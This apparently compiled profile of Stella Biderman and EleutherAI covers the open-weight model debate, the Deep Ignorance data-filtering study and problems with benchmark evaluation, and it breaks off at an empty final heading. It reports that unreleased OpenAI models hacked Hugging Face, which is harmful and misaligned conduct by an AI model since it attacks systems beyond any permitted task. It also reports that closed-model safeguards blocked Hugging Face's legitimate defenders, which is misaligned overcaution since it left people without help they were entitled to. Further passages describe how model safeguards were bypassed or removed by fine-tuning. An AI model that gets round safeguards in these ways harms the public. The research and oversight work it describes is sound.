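# Stella Biderman's X account: views on open-source AI, evaluation and policy

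## Who Stella Biderman is and what the account contains

Stella Biderman is a mathematician and AI researcher who runs EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds large language models, datasets and testing software and releases them for free. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Biderman posts on X as @BlancheMinerva, and the surviving posts are about which models outsiders can examine, whether published test results mean what people think they mean, and how companies and governments behave.

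On a personal site archived in late 2023, Biderman lists bachelor's degrees in mathematics and in philosophy from the University of Chicago, both from 2016, and a 2022 master's in computer science from Georgia Tech. For years she worked on EleutherAI alongside a job at Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm. *Making AI Research Transparent and Accessible*, a Booz Allen staff profile from early 2024, describes her as a Lead Scientist and includes her argument that somebody should train and publish models for people who can't afford to train their own. The firm was evidently comfortable with this view, though her X profile at one point said "My employer disowns my tweets."

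### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started the group as a Discord server in July 2020. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, a language model unusually large for its time, and only selected researchers could use it. Members of the server wanted to build their own. According to EleutherAI's account of its first year, nobody expected to get very far, but Leahy had access to many of Google's AI chips and it was the height of the pandemic. They first called the server LibreAI, then soon renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty.

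OpenAI had not released its training data or much detail about it, so EleutherAI assembled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, and published it at the turn of 2021. The next day Biderman, who is not one of the three founders but was already speaking for the project, announced a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave that involved no money. CoreWeave would supply the processors to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", try to shrink the model so that it was easier to run, and publish it for anyone to use.

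The group then left two smaller models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, on members' hard drives for months because it thought of them as practice. When it released them in March 2021, the interest surprised everyone. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed that June. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, came out in February 2022 and was then the largest language model anyone could freely download.

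EleutherAI nearly ended after the release. Several leaders left to take jobs or start companies. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, which works on making AI systems safe. EleutherAI's longer history of 2021 and 2022 describes that spring and summer as an "identity crisis" in which members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. Biderman had offers from language-model companies but instead turned to a plan to make EleutherAI a proper institution. She reasoned that you can't keep people if you teach them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then ask them to work for free.

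The institute began in early 2023. According to EleutherAI's announcement, it had more than twenty regular contributors working full-time on research, with Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit in charge and Leahy on the board. Grants and donations funded it. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* listed Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave and Canva among the funders, some of which had a commercial stake in models being free to download. Readers of the account should probably keep that in mind, although the group was enthusiastic about openness before it received most of the money.

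By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had slipped to a three-way tie for sixth among public models, and researchers no longer depended on EleutherAI for one. EleutherAI turned to studying how models work and how they learn. Its first big product of this phase was Pythia, a family of models of different sizes published with more than 140 snapshots from training. Its other main project is the LM Evaluation Harness, open software that runs many different tests on language models in the same way.

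EleutherAI is still small, with what it reports as 15 staff, some of them part-time, and a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its *Staff* page lists Biderman as executive director over a language team, an interpretability team (which tries to work out what happens inside a model) and a head of policy. Current projects include the Common Pile, a training collection made only of openly licensed text, and safeguards meant to keep working in models that anyone can download and modify. The group's stated mission has changed little since 2020. It says that decisions about AI shouldn't belong only to the employees of a handful of companies, and that independent researchers need to be able to study the technology.

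### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Most of what Biderman argues about turns on what a developer hands over, so the vocabulary matters.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and "20B" means 20 billion of them. Training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and uses a broad body of text. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's behaviour, for instance by turning a text predictor into a polite assistant. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

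A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes such a service as a hidden procedure that turns input text into output text. (Arnett works at EleutherAI, as Biderman does, but the paper's definitions are ordinary ones.) The procedure may include secret instructions placed before the user's question, filters, a web search, or more than one model. Somebody who tests ChatGPT in a browser is therefore testing a product, and can't tell which part of it produced a good answer. The product also changes. On one benchmark that asks whether a number is prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

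Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Michaelov and colleagues also require the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the model's design, and enough code to run the model and get the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Anyone who keeps a copy has a version that no one else can change.

A fully open model, such as Pythia, comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is only open-weight. Weights alone are enough to measure what a model does, but they may not be enough to explain why it does it, because the answer may lie in a document in the pretraining data. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are of no use for research on a model's inner mechanisms, and that open-weight models are sometimes sufficient, but that such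 research sometimes requires the training data or code too.

Biderman's posts often use the looser phrase "open source", which doesn't always match these categories. In a Bluesky post of 23 July 2025, Biderman (2025) congratulated the Chinese lab Moonshot on writing a modified licence that was "still open source", then tried to list every model that had ever been the most powerful open-source one in the world. The list runs from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1, with question marks where she couldn't remember, and three of the entries are EleutherAI's. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so "open source" in that post can't have meant fully open. Which of the two categories she means is worth checking each time.

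### What survives of the account

Biderman's best-preserved X posts are long threads that go through a paper, a talk or a plot piece by piece. Other posts announce research from EleutherAI and its collaborators. She also posts much blunter verdicts, a sentence or two long, on companies, laws and other people's papers.

The readable record of the account is patchy. Services such as Thread Reader and Typefully hold single-page copies of X threads, mostly from 2021 to 2023, and at least one X post from June 2026 is also readable. Bluesky, a rival network where Biderman posts as @stellaathena, is the better source for the years between, though the readable posts there begin in late 2024. She also started a personal blog in 2026.

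These copies are a poor guide to what the account is like day to day. A thread is usually archived because its writer or a reader thought it worth keeping, which favours long explanations over replies, jokes and quick corrections. Readers can't tell from the copies how often Biderman posts about a subject, or how the views she expressed on X developed between 2023 and 2026. If no post about a particular law survives, she may well have written several. In one copy of her Bluesky feed, covering June to October 2025, 13 of the two dozen entries are reposts of other people's posts, which are weaker evidence of her views than posts she wrote herself.

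The threads are a good record of how Biderman reads other people's work. In August 2021 Biderman commented live on X on a Stanford workshop about "foundation models", a term that Stanford researchers had introduced that month for models trained on broad data that other people then adapt to many tasks. Among other things, Biderman objected to the name. It isn't a neutral label, since a foundation is something that others are supposed to build on. The term spread anyway, and Biderman's own organisation, EleutherAI, now promises research on "open-source foundation models" in its mission statement. That doesn't prove Biderman came round to the term, since organisations use the words their readers know.

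### The loss-curve thread

The other early thread is more technical and shows the method better. It is undated, but Biderman calls Google's PaLM model recent, which places the thread in the spring of 2022, a few months after GPT-NeoX-20B finished training.

In *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?*, BlancheMinerva compared the loss curves for GPT-NeoX-20B with a much-copied plot from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI published in 2020. A loss curve tracks how badly a model predicts the next token as training goes on, so lower is better. In the OpenAI plot, the loss drops in an early "burn-in" phase, bends, drops again, bends a second time and then flattens out. BlancheMinerva asked why the burn-in was missing from her curves.

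Biderman had asked the question on EleutherAI's Discord server an hour earlier, and an observer called thrasher had answered that her plot started too far to the right.

OpenAI's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal distances along it multiply the number of tokens by equal amounts. The two bends come just before 100 million and just before 1 billion tokens, and they take up a lot of room on the page. But GPT-NeoX-20B trained on 400 billion tokens, and 1 billion is only 0.25% of that. Biderman recorded the first loss value at step 300. Each step took in about 3.1 million tokens, so the model had already trained on roughly 930 million, and both bends were over or nearly over before that first value. PaLM had about twice as much training text, so the same two bends would fall within half that share of its run.

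In the thread, Biderman puts the end of the burn-in at about 20 million tokens, or 0.05% of the training run, but 20 million out of 400 billion is 0.005%. A later post applies the 0.05% to the bend just before 100 million tokens, but 100 million would be 0.025%. The phase is still missing after these corrections, because 20, 100 and 200 million tokens all come well before step 300. Biderman also says that the three-month run got past everything in OpenAI's plot within two days. At an even pace, it would have passed the second bend in about five hours.

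A lot happens in the other 99.75% of training, which is why Biderman wrote the thread. She posted benchmark results for GPT-NeoX-20B that all come after the second bend, where OpenAI's plot looks flat. By the end of training, the model scored 0.720 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and 0.779 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. In the part of training that OpenAI's plot shows in most detail, a model still produces garbage and can't spell.

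Biderman opens the thread by saying that OpenAI's plot has "almost no bearing" on the training curves of very large models. This is a sound warning about how people read the plot, but she doesn't present it as an argument against the scaling laws themselves, and it isn't one. Those laws describe how loss depends on model size and the amount of data. She also allows that the early phase of training may matter. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that during this phase models get much better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and form "induction heads", small circuits that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came after it. Biderman said she hadn't looked into this yet.

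This thread shows what EleutherAI means by open research. *EleutherAI*, a workshop paper about how the group works, describes doing research entirely in public, so that anyone can watch and contribute at every stage. Here the head of a model's training effort didn't understand her own chart, asked about it in a public chat room, got the answer from someone using a nickname, and posted the whole story, including the embarrassing part. During the training run, the group had also left its live log public without telling people, to see who would notice. The first outsider who did was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

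At the end of the thread, Biderman offered checkpoints from the middle of GPT-NeoX-20B's training to anyone who sent a message, and said EleutherAI would supply free computing power to researchers who had none. Saving those checkpoints had crashed the run more than once, because members forgot to clear the disk they were filling. EleutherAI's history of the period, written around the start of 2023, reports that no serious requests had come in by then. Pythia's checkpoints went online in December 2022 for anyone to download without asking, and two papers cited the models within a week.

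## The case for open model releases and the case against

EleutherAI's oldest argument for openness is scientific. A language model picks up its abilities and faults during training, and to trace when it learned something, you need its checkpoints and training data as well as the finished model.

### Pythia and the scientific case

Biderman said in a 2023 interview that Pythia began with the question of what a family of language models would look like if somebody designed it from the ground up for research. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) reviewed the existing families and found none suitable. Researchers could get only eight checkpoints for some BLOOM models and only the final model for GPT-2.

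So the group trained its own models at eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, for a total of 16 models. Within each set, it trained every model on the same text in the same order. The group saved 154 checkpoints of each model, 144 at even intervals and ten from the first 512 steps. Those ten cover almost exactly the part of training missing from Biderman's loss curves for GPT-NeoX-20B.

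Because the order of the training data is fixed, a researcher can take any checkpoint and list all the data the model had been trained on by then. One of the paper's findings depends on this. Other researchers had already noticed that models do better on questions about subjects that appear often in their training data, but they had too few checkpoints to see when the link appears. In Pythia, the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show it after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, and the smaller ones mostly never do. Finding this requires counting words in the data, testing the models at many points during training, and knowing that the small and large models were trained on the same data.

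Biderman and colleagues also ran an experiment that outsiders can't run on ChatGPT or DeepSeek-R1, because it requires more than a model's weights. They repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the pronouns in that text changed to feminine ones, and the resulting models scored as less biased on a gender-bias benchmark.

This is a good argument for fully open models, but it is weaker for most of the models now in dispute. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert puts Pythia among the few fully open families. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, which include most of the powerful models, are only open-weight. So the releases that worry people most are less useful than fully open models for the kind of research Pythia supports.

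Open models still have some value for science. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Lessons from the hacks* (2026) that outsiders can study large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) and test alignment methods only if they have open models close to the frontier. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He also thinks self-interest drives nearly everyone in the debate, including academics.

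### The June 2026 exchange

In June 2026 Biderman posted on X that the major AI companies do actual harm and open-source AI doesn't, and that talk of future danger distracts from this. The post quotes Florian Brand, who makes a podcast with Lambert, on which models bad actors had used, and Brand's evidence pointed mostly to closed ones. Lambert later cited a post by Brand to support the view that closed models have arguably caused more of the harm so far.

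A reply in the exchange gave another possible explanation for the same evidence, which is that people misuse closed models more only because those models are stronger and easier to use. If so, restricting them could move the misuse to open models.

The reply disputes what Brand's evidence predicts, not the evidence itself, and its strength depends on the gap between the best closed and open models. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, put the gap at six to twelve months. Lambert put it at three to nine months in August 2026. A fall 2026 report from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, put it at two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page. These estimates probably don't measure the same thing, and Hugging Face has an interest in reporting a small gap. But if the gap is only a few months, a criminal who loses access to a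 closed model doesn't lose much by switching to an open one.

Both sides gained more evidence over the rest of 2026. In September, Anthropic published a threat report on misuse of its closed Claude models across seven areas of harm. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes cases including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits in bulk. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds a Chinese operation that used Claude to score social media posts by political sensitivity and to flag people for "control". A finding from Google strongly supports Brand's argument. Xanthorox, an underground service sold to criminals as an independent model, ran on commercial closed models whose safeguards its makers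 had bypassed.

Companies have also caused harm without any criminal involved. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was still developing hacked into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's defenders turned to closed models for help, but the safeguards on those models got in the way, because defending against a cyberattack looks a lot like carrying one out. The defenders then used an open model, which worked. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* emphasizes this incident, and fairly, because the frontier labs had been describing open models as the threat and closed models as the defense.

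But open-source AI is already causing harm, contrary to the claim that it does none. According to the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), the security firms SentinelOne and Censys found criminals using thousands of open models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, for scams, phishing, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details deserve some caution. Tangermann (2026), in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*, also links partly or fully open models to a major surge in child sexual abuse material online.

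The two records are also hard to compare. Anthropic could write its report because it can see what its customers type, but nobody can see what people do with weights on their own computers. A public tally of misuse would therefore overstate closed models' share by an unknown amount, even if criminals used both kinds equally. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe, who favours wide access, still expects serious attackers to avoid closed models because the companies' dedicated teams would catch and block them. The Anthropic report suggests that plenty of attackers use closed models anyway, but it can't show how many others avoid them.

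### Weights that nobody can recall

The general case against open release starts from the fact that a developer can't undo a release, so the argument doesn't depend on how much misuse has already occurred. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add filters, ban users or switch it off. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't change or recall their copies, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Developers who are unsure how dangerous a model is therefore have a reason to wait, since they can still release it later.

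*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed, with full release only after credible evidence that the developer can deal with the risks. Artzi, who is sympathetic to open models, grants that a closed model's safeguards aren't foolproof but compares them to keeping a pistol in a locked cabinet rather than on the table.

The usual answer is to ask about marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a search engine or an older model gives the same help, publishing one more model changes little. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2025 before it released the weights of gpt-oss. It delayed the release for more testing, trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that the result wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than models people could already get. Transformer's *Can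 open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that users have since published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but it works less well for a long series of them. Each new model becomes one of the "existing tools" against which developers judge the next, so each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. Transformer makes a related complaint, that OpenAI's own internal rules led it to measure gpt-oss against a shifting baseline. The baseline can also be hard to establish. An earlier US government review, NTIA's public safety analysis, found it unclear how much open models add to biological and chemical weapons risk beyond what closed models and search engines already contribute.

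The remaining question is whether attackers or defenders gain more when everybody has the same model. Saxe gives the best reasons for optimism about cybersecurity. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software, so they can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. And a skilled team could already break into almost any organization, so attackers have less to gain from AI than defenders do.

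Events in 2026 provided a rough test of this. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and warned that the fallout could be severe if such abilities spread to people who wouldn't use them safely. According to Lambert, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 reached the same level that August. More than a month later, he saw little public sign of disaster and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked.

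A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by the earlier view but is nervous about it, and admits that "fine" understates how expensive and turbulent the period was. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), a podcast from that month, Lambert and Brand ask, among other questions, "Were we wrong about the risks of open-weight models and cybersecurity?"

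Lambert's post describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert replies that a real attacker would still have to get people to the page, and that finding a flaw is one step of several. That's true, but finding the flaw is the step that used to need an expert. The disclosures are weaker evidence, because somebody can now fix each disclosed flaw, and you'd expect a sudden rise in their number if defenders were using AI well. Black October is evidence of a rough transition, but it doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders are winning.

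Defenders have a harder job in biology than in software, because nobody can protect a population from a new virus in days, the way a company can often fix a software flaw.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper with Biderman as its last-named author, offers a technical answer to this problem. It was a joint project of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Developers usually make a model safe in post-training, by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The model still retains the dangerous knowledge, and a little fine-tuning (further training on chosen text) brings it back. Earlier safeguards of this kind generally failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model would not learn it.

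The filter has two stages. A language model first compiled a list of telltale terms, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched the training data for these terms, which takes little computation, and let through every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier separated the flagged documents that were about the dangerous topics from those that were ordinary biology. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

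The group then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as the Pythia model of that size. It trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on another 50 billion with more instructional and specialist material. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, the group skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, including harmless ones.

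The group tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but correlates with dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right. The filtered models scored near chance, which is 25% with four options, and the group saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, or about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood.

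It's a real improvement. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the model's training data, and an attacker has to find that much suitable text and know how to train a model on it. That will stop a lot of people, but not a capable organization. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, says that the benefits of open weights are hard to overstate and that enough work can undo any safeguard built into a model's parameters.

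The bigger limit of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if somebody puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool that finds it. The company behind a closed model can control which tools and documents the model can access, but the user of an open-weight model makes that choice. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, partly protects against this. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

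Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A filter can recognize documents about pathogens, but hacking skill grows out of ordinary programming, and filtering out programming would probably make the product much worse. So filtering helps most with biology, where defenders are weakest, and would do little about the kind of flaw-finding that Epoch AI tested. It also does nothing about models people have already downloaded.

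The authors published models trained on both filtered and unfiltered data so that others could attack the safeguards and study the effects of removing the data. On Bluesky in August 2025, Biderman promoted the work more bluntly by reposting a journalist's summary, which said that anyone worried that AI could teach people to build bioweapons shouldn't teach it how. The attached article says one of the authors criticized the big companies for keeping such research to themselves.

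### The August 2026 interview

A year later Biderman discussed safety more broadly on *The Information Bottleneck*, a podcast by the AI researchers Shwartz-Ziv and Roush. She said that if the goal is to make the world as safe as possible, people shouldn't be developing frontier models, "just full stop". She had long expected faster progress than most people did, she said, but the recent pace had surprised even her. In her view the way to a safer world is to make AI less agentic, meaning less able to pursue a goal through many steps on its own. She saw no reason to think wide access to AI would favour cyberattackers over defenders in the long run.

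Somebody who believes all this can still defend open release. The remark about frontier models is conditional, and Biderman has other goals, including democracy, which she raised in the same interview. A person can wish that nobody were building these systems and still think that the few companies building them shouldn't be the only ones who understand them. EleutherAI's record is also consistent with this view. It publishes fairly small models for research, and it tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge from some of them.

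The cybersecurity claim is reasonable, but "in the long run" allows for several very bad years first, so Black October can't refute it. Biderman also said that giving defenders access to AI makes the world more secure on average, and the Hugging Face incident is a fair example. But defenders can have access without everybody having the weights. Saxe wants companies to offer their best cybersecurity abilities widely through closed models, with monitoring and quick responses to abuse. Saxe also wants more open releases, but has to argue for those separately, partly by saying that it would be risky for American labs to abandon the market.

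Her wish for less agentic AI is harder to reconcile with open release. A company that runs a closed model can limit how long the model works alone and which tools it can use. Publishing the weights gives up that control, because anyone with the skill can then build the model into an agent or train it to act more independently. Filtering biology papers out of the training data doesn't help, since the ability to act independently doesn't come from a specific set of facts that a filter could remove. The loss of control hardly matters for a 12-billion-parameter research model from 2023, but it matters a great deal for something like GLM-5.3. Biderman's June post defends "open-source AI" without distinguishing between the two.

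## Criticism of how AI models are evaluated

Test scores are the basis for estimates of how far open models trail closed ones and for many claims about how dangerous a model is. Two groups can run what they believe is the same benchmark on the same model and get very different numbers. EleutherAI maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, its open software for running benchmarks, largely to prevent this.

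### How the harness marks an answer

On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the harness gives the model the question, attaches each possible answer in turn, and records the probability the model assigns to that answer, instead of asking the model to pick one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is tiny, so the harness adds their logarithms instead. The resulting log-probabilities are negative, and the most probable answer has the one closest to zero.

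In an invented example, a model is asked who launched the first artificial satellite. Answer A is "France", which is 6 bytes long (in plain English text, a byte is one character), and answer B is "the Soviet Union", which is 16. If the model gives A a log-probability of −6 and B one of −8, A is about seven times as probable as B, so the model gets the question wrong on the raw score.

But the raw score penalizes long answers, because each extra token can only lower the total. The harness can instead divide the score by the answer's length in bytes. A then gets −6/6 = −1 per byte and B gets −8/16 = −0.5 per byte. B now scores higher, so the same model gets the question right.

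Neither rule is correct in general. Dividing by length can favor longer answers too much. "Union" is nearly certain after "the Soviet", so those last bytes add to answer B's length while barely lowering its probability.

The layout of the question can matter even more. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested several models on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two common layouts. In the first, the harness scores the text of each answer, as above. In the second, the prompt lists the options by letter and the model has to supply the letter. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.4% in the first layout and 26.5% in the second, which is about as good as guessing. On the harder part, Mistral-7B improved from 50.1% in the first layout to 72.4% in the second. Its lead over GPT-NeoX-20B on the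 harder questions was 12 points in the first layout and 46 in the second.

GPT-NeoX-20B failed to follow the lettered format. Biderman and colleagues write that if that format had been standard, they could have concluded that their training data was garbage and wasted a lot of time on the wrong problem. The scores from both formats are accurate, though, and the lettered-format score matters to anyone who needs a model to fill in lettered forms.

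A model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, differs by several points depending on whether you average over questions or over subjects. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has only 164 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of nearly eight points. The harness reports a standard error by default, but this covers only the chance involved in which questions were included in the benchmark. To measure how much a model's answers vary from run to run, you have to run it several times.

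Much of this no longer applies to frontier models. Many companies' services don't return the probabilities that the harness needs, so testers let the model write an answer and then check it. They then have to recognize when two differently worded answers mean the same thing, which multiple choice avoids. The best automatic tools for this are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

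Outsiders can't check some published scores. According to the 2024 paper, the field lets developers "grade their own homework." In April 2022 Biderman went through the claims in Google's PaLM paper in a thread on X, but she couldn't run the model because Google hadn't released it. She and her colleagues later listed PaLM among the models whose only scores are the ones their developers chose to publish. Meta's researchers had to copy PaLM's scores from Google's report to compare the model with Llama.

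When people disagree about how to run a benchmark, the harness also follows whatever procedure the developers of large models agree on, even if the benchmark's official code differs. Biderman and colleagues argue that when nobody else can run a model, copying its developer's procedure is the only way to make a consistent comparison, and that many users will follow the big developers anyway. The rule is a sensible way to compare scores, but it lets the companies that gain most from lenient scoring decide how models are scored.

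### When the test is in the training data

A consistent scoring rule doesn't help if the benchmark's questions and answers were in the model's training data. Researchers call this test-set contamination, and it's hard to avoid when developers train on much of the web. Biderman and eleven co-authors contaminated models on purpose to study it in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). They used MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Earlier studies had mostly used tests with very short answers, while MATH requires a model to write the whole solution.

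The group trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into the training data. The models are so small because training a separate one for each combination of size and number of copies is expensive.

With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores rose to the maximum. When the group then reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. The models had memorized the solutions and learned no general mathematics from them.

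Even one leaked copy affected the models' loss. The group fitted a curve to the clean models to estimate how low their loss on the test set could go with unlimited computing power. Almost all the contaminated models had a loss below that estimate, including most of those trained on a single copy. The estimate assumes that a curve fitted to five very small models holds for any amount of computing power.

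The 100-copy threshold probably doesn't carry over to large models either. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its data. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would take more than 100,000 copies. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from a given number of copies, which would lower the threshold, but also that extra fresh data dilutes the effect.

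The more useful finding for testers is how a model's chance of reciting a memorized solution changes with the solution's length. The model has to get every token right. At 99% accuracy per token, it would finish a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token one less than 2% of the time. In practice, each correct token makes the next one easier, and the loss on token number t falls roughly as E + A/t^α, where E, A and α are constants fitted to the model. If E is above zero, the chance of finishing shrinks exponentially with length. If E is about zero and α is at most 1, the chance shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is about zero and α is above 1, the chance levels off above zero, so the model can recite solutions of any length.

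Testers can disrupt a model's recall of memorized answers by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. Going from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low contamination but cut them by a factor of up to forty at high contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a "truth serum," which is a bit strong for models with almost no mathematical ability to reveal. A high temperature would damage both kinds of answers in a large model that has memorized some and can work out others, so rewording the questions looks like the better check.

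The study also found a bug in EleutherAI's own harness. When the group ran MATH's official solutions through the harness, it marked only about 70% of them correct. The group fixed the bug with the harness's developers and warns that scores from one version of the test before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. A mistake in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it, though outsiders could read this one's code.

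### Who gets to do the testing

Keeping a benchmark's questions private should prevent contamination, provided that the company being tested can't get them. After OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, critics complained that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Epoch AI replied that its contract had kept it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, but admitted that it should have been more open. It also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding some back to check results independently. This answers the charge of cheating reasonably well, but a company can gain from knowing the questions without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model.

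AI companies now offer outsiders much closer access. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access that the public lacks. Biderman announced a blog post in 2026 arguing that embedded evaluators don't suit the present problems. Her position seems at first to conflict with her objection to developers evaluating their own models.

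Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the opposing case. Outsiders used to test the final checkpoint shortly before release. That couldn't have caught the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's unfinished models, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which you can't learn by testing the models alone. Apollo is preparing to be an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the answer, but its argument is good.

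The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

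The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Still, outsiders could not have studied this properly.

The access also led METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

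Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered, which many auditors can't do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But outside researchers can't examine the same evidence and reach a different conclusion, and Biderman's work on evaluation is mostly about whether they can. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with a company's right to redact anything non-public.

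Companies may also give evaluators less access than they promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo Research supports embedded evaluations, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

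So Biderman's claim is too broad if the problem is what happens inside a company before release. But embedding would still leave the public having to take someone's word for it, because it only changes whom they have to trust.

### Safety claims that move

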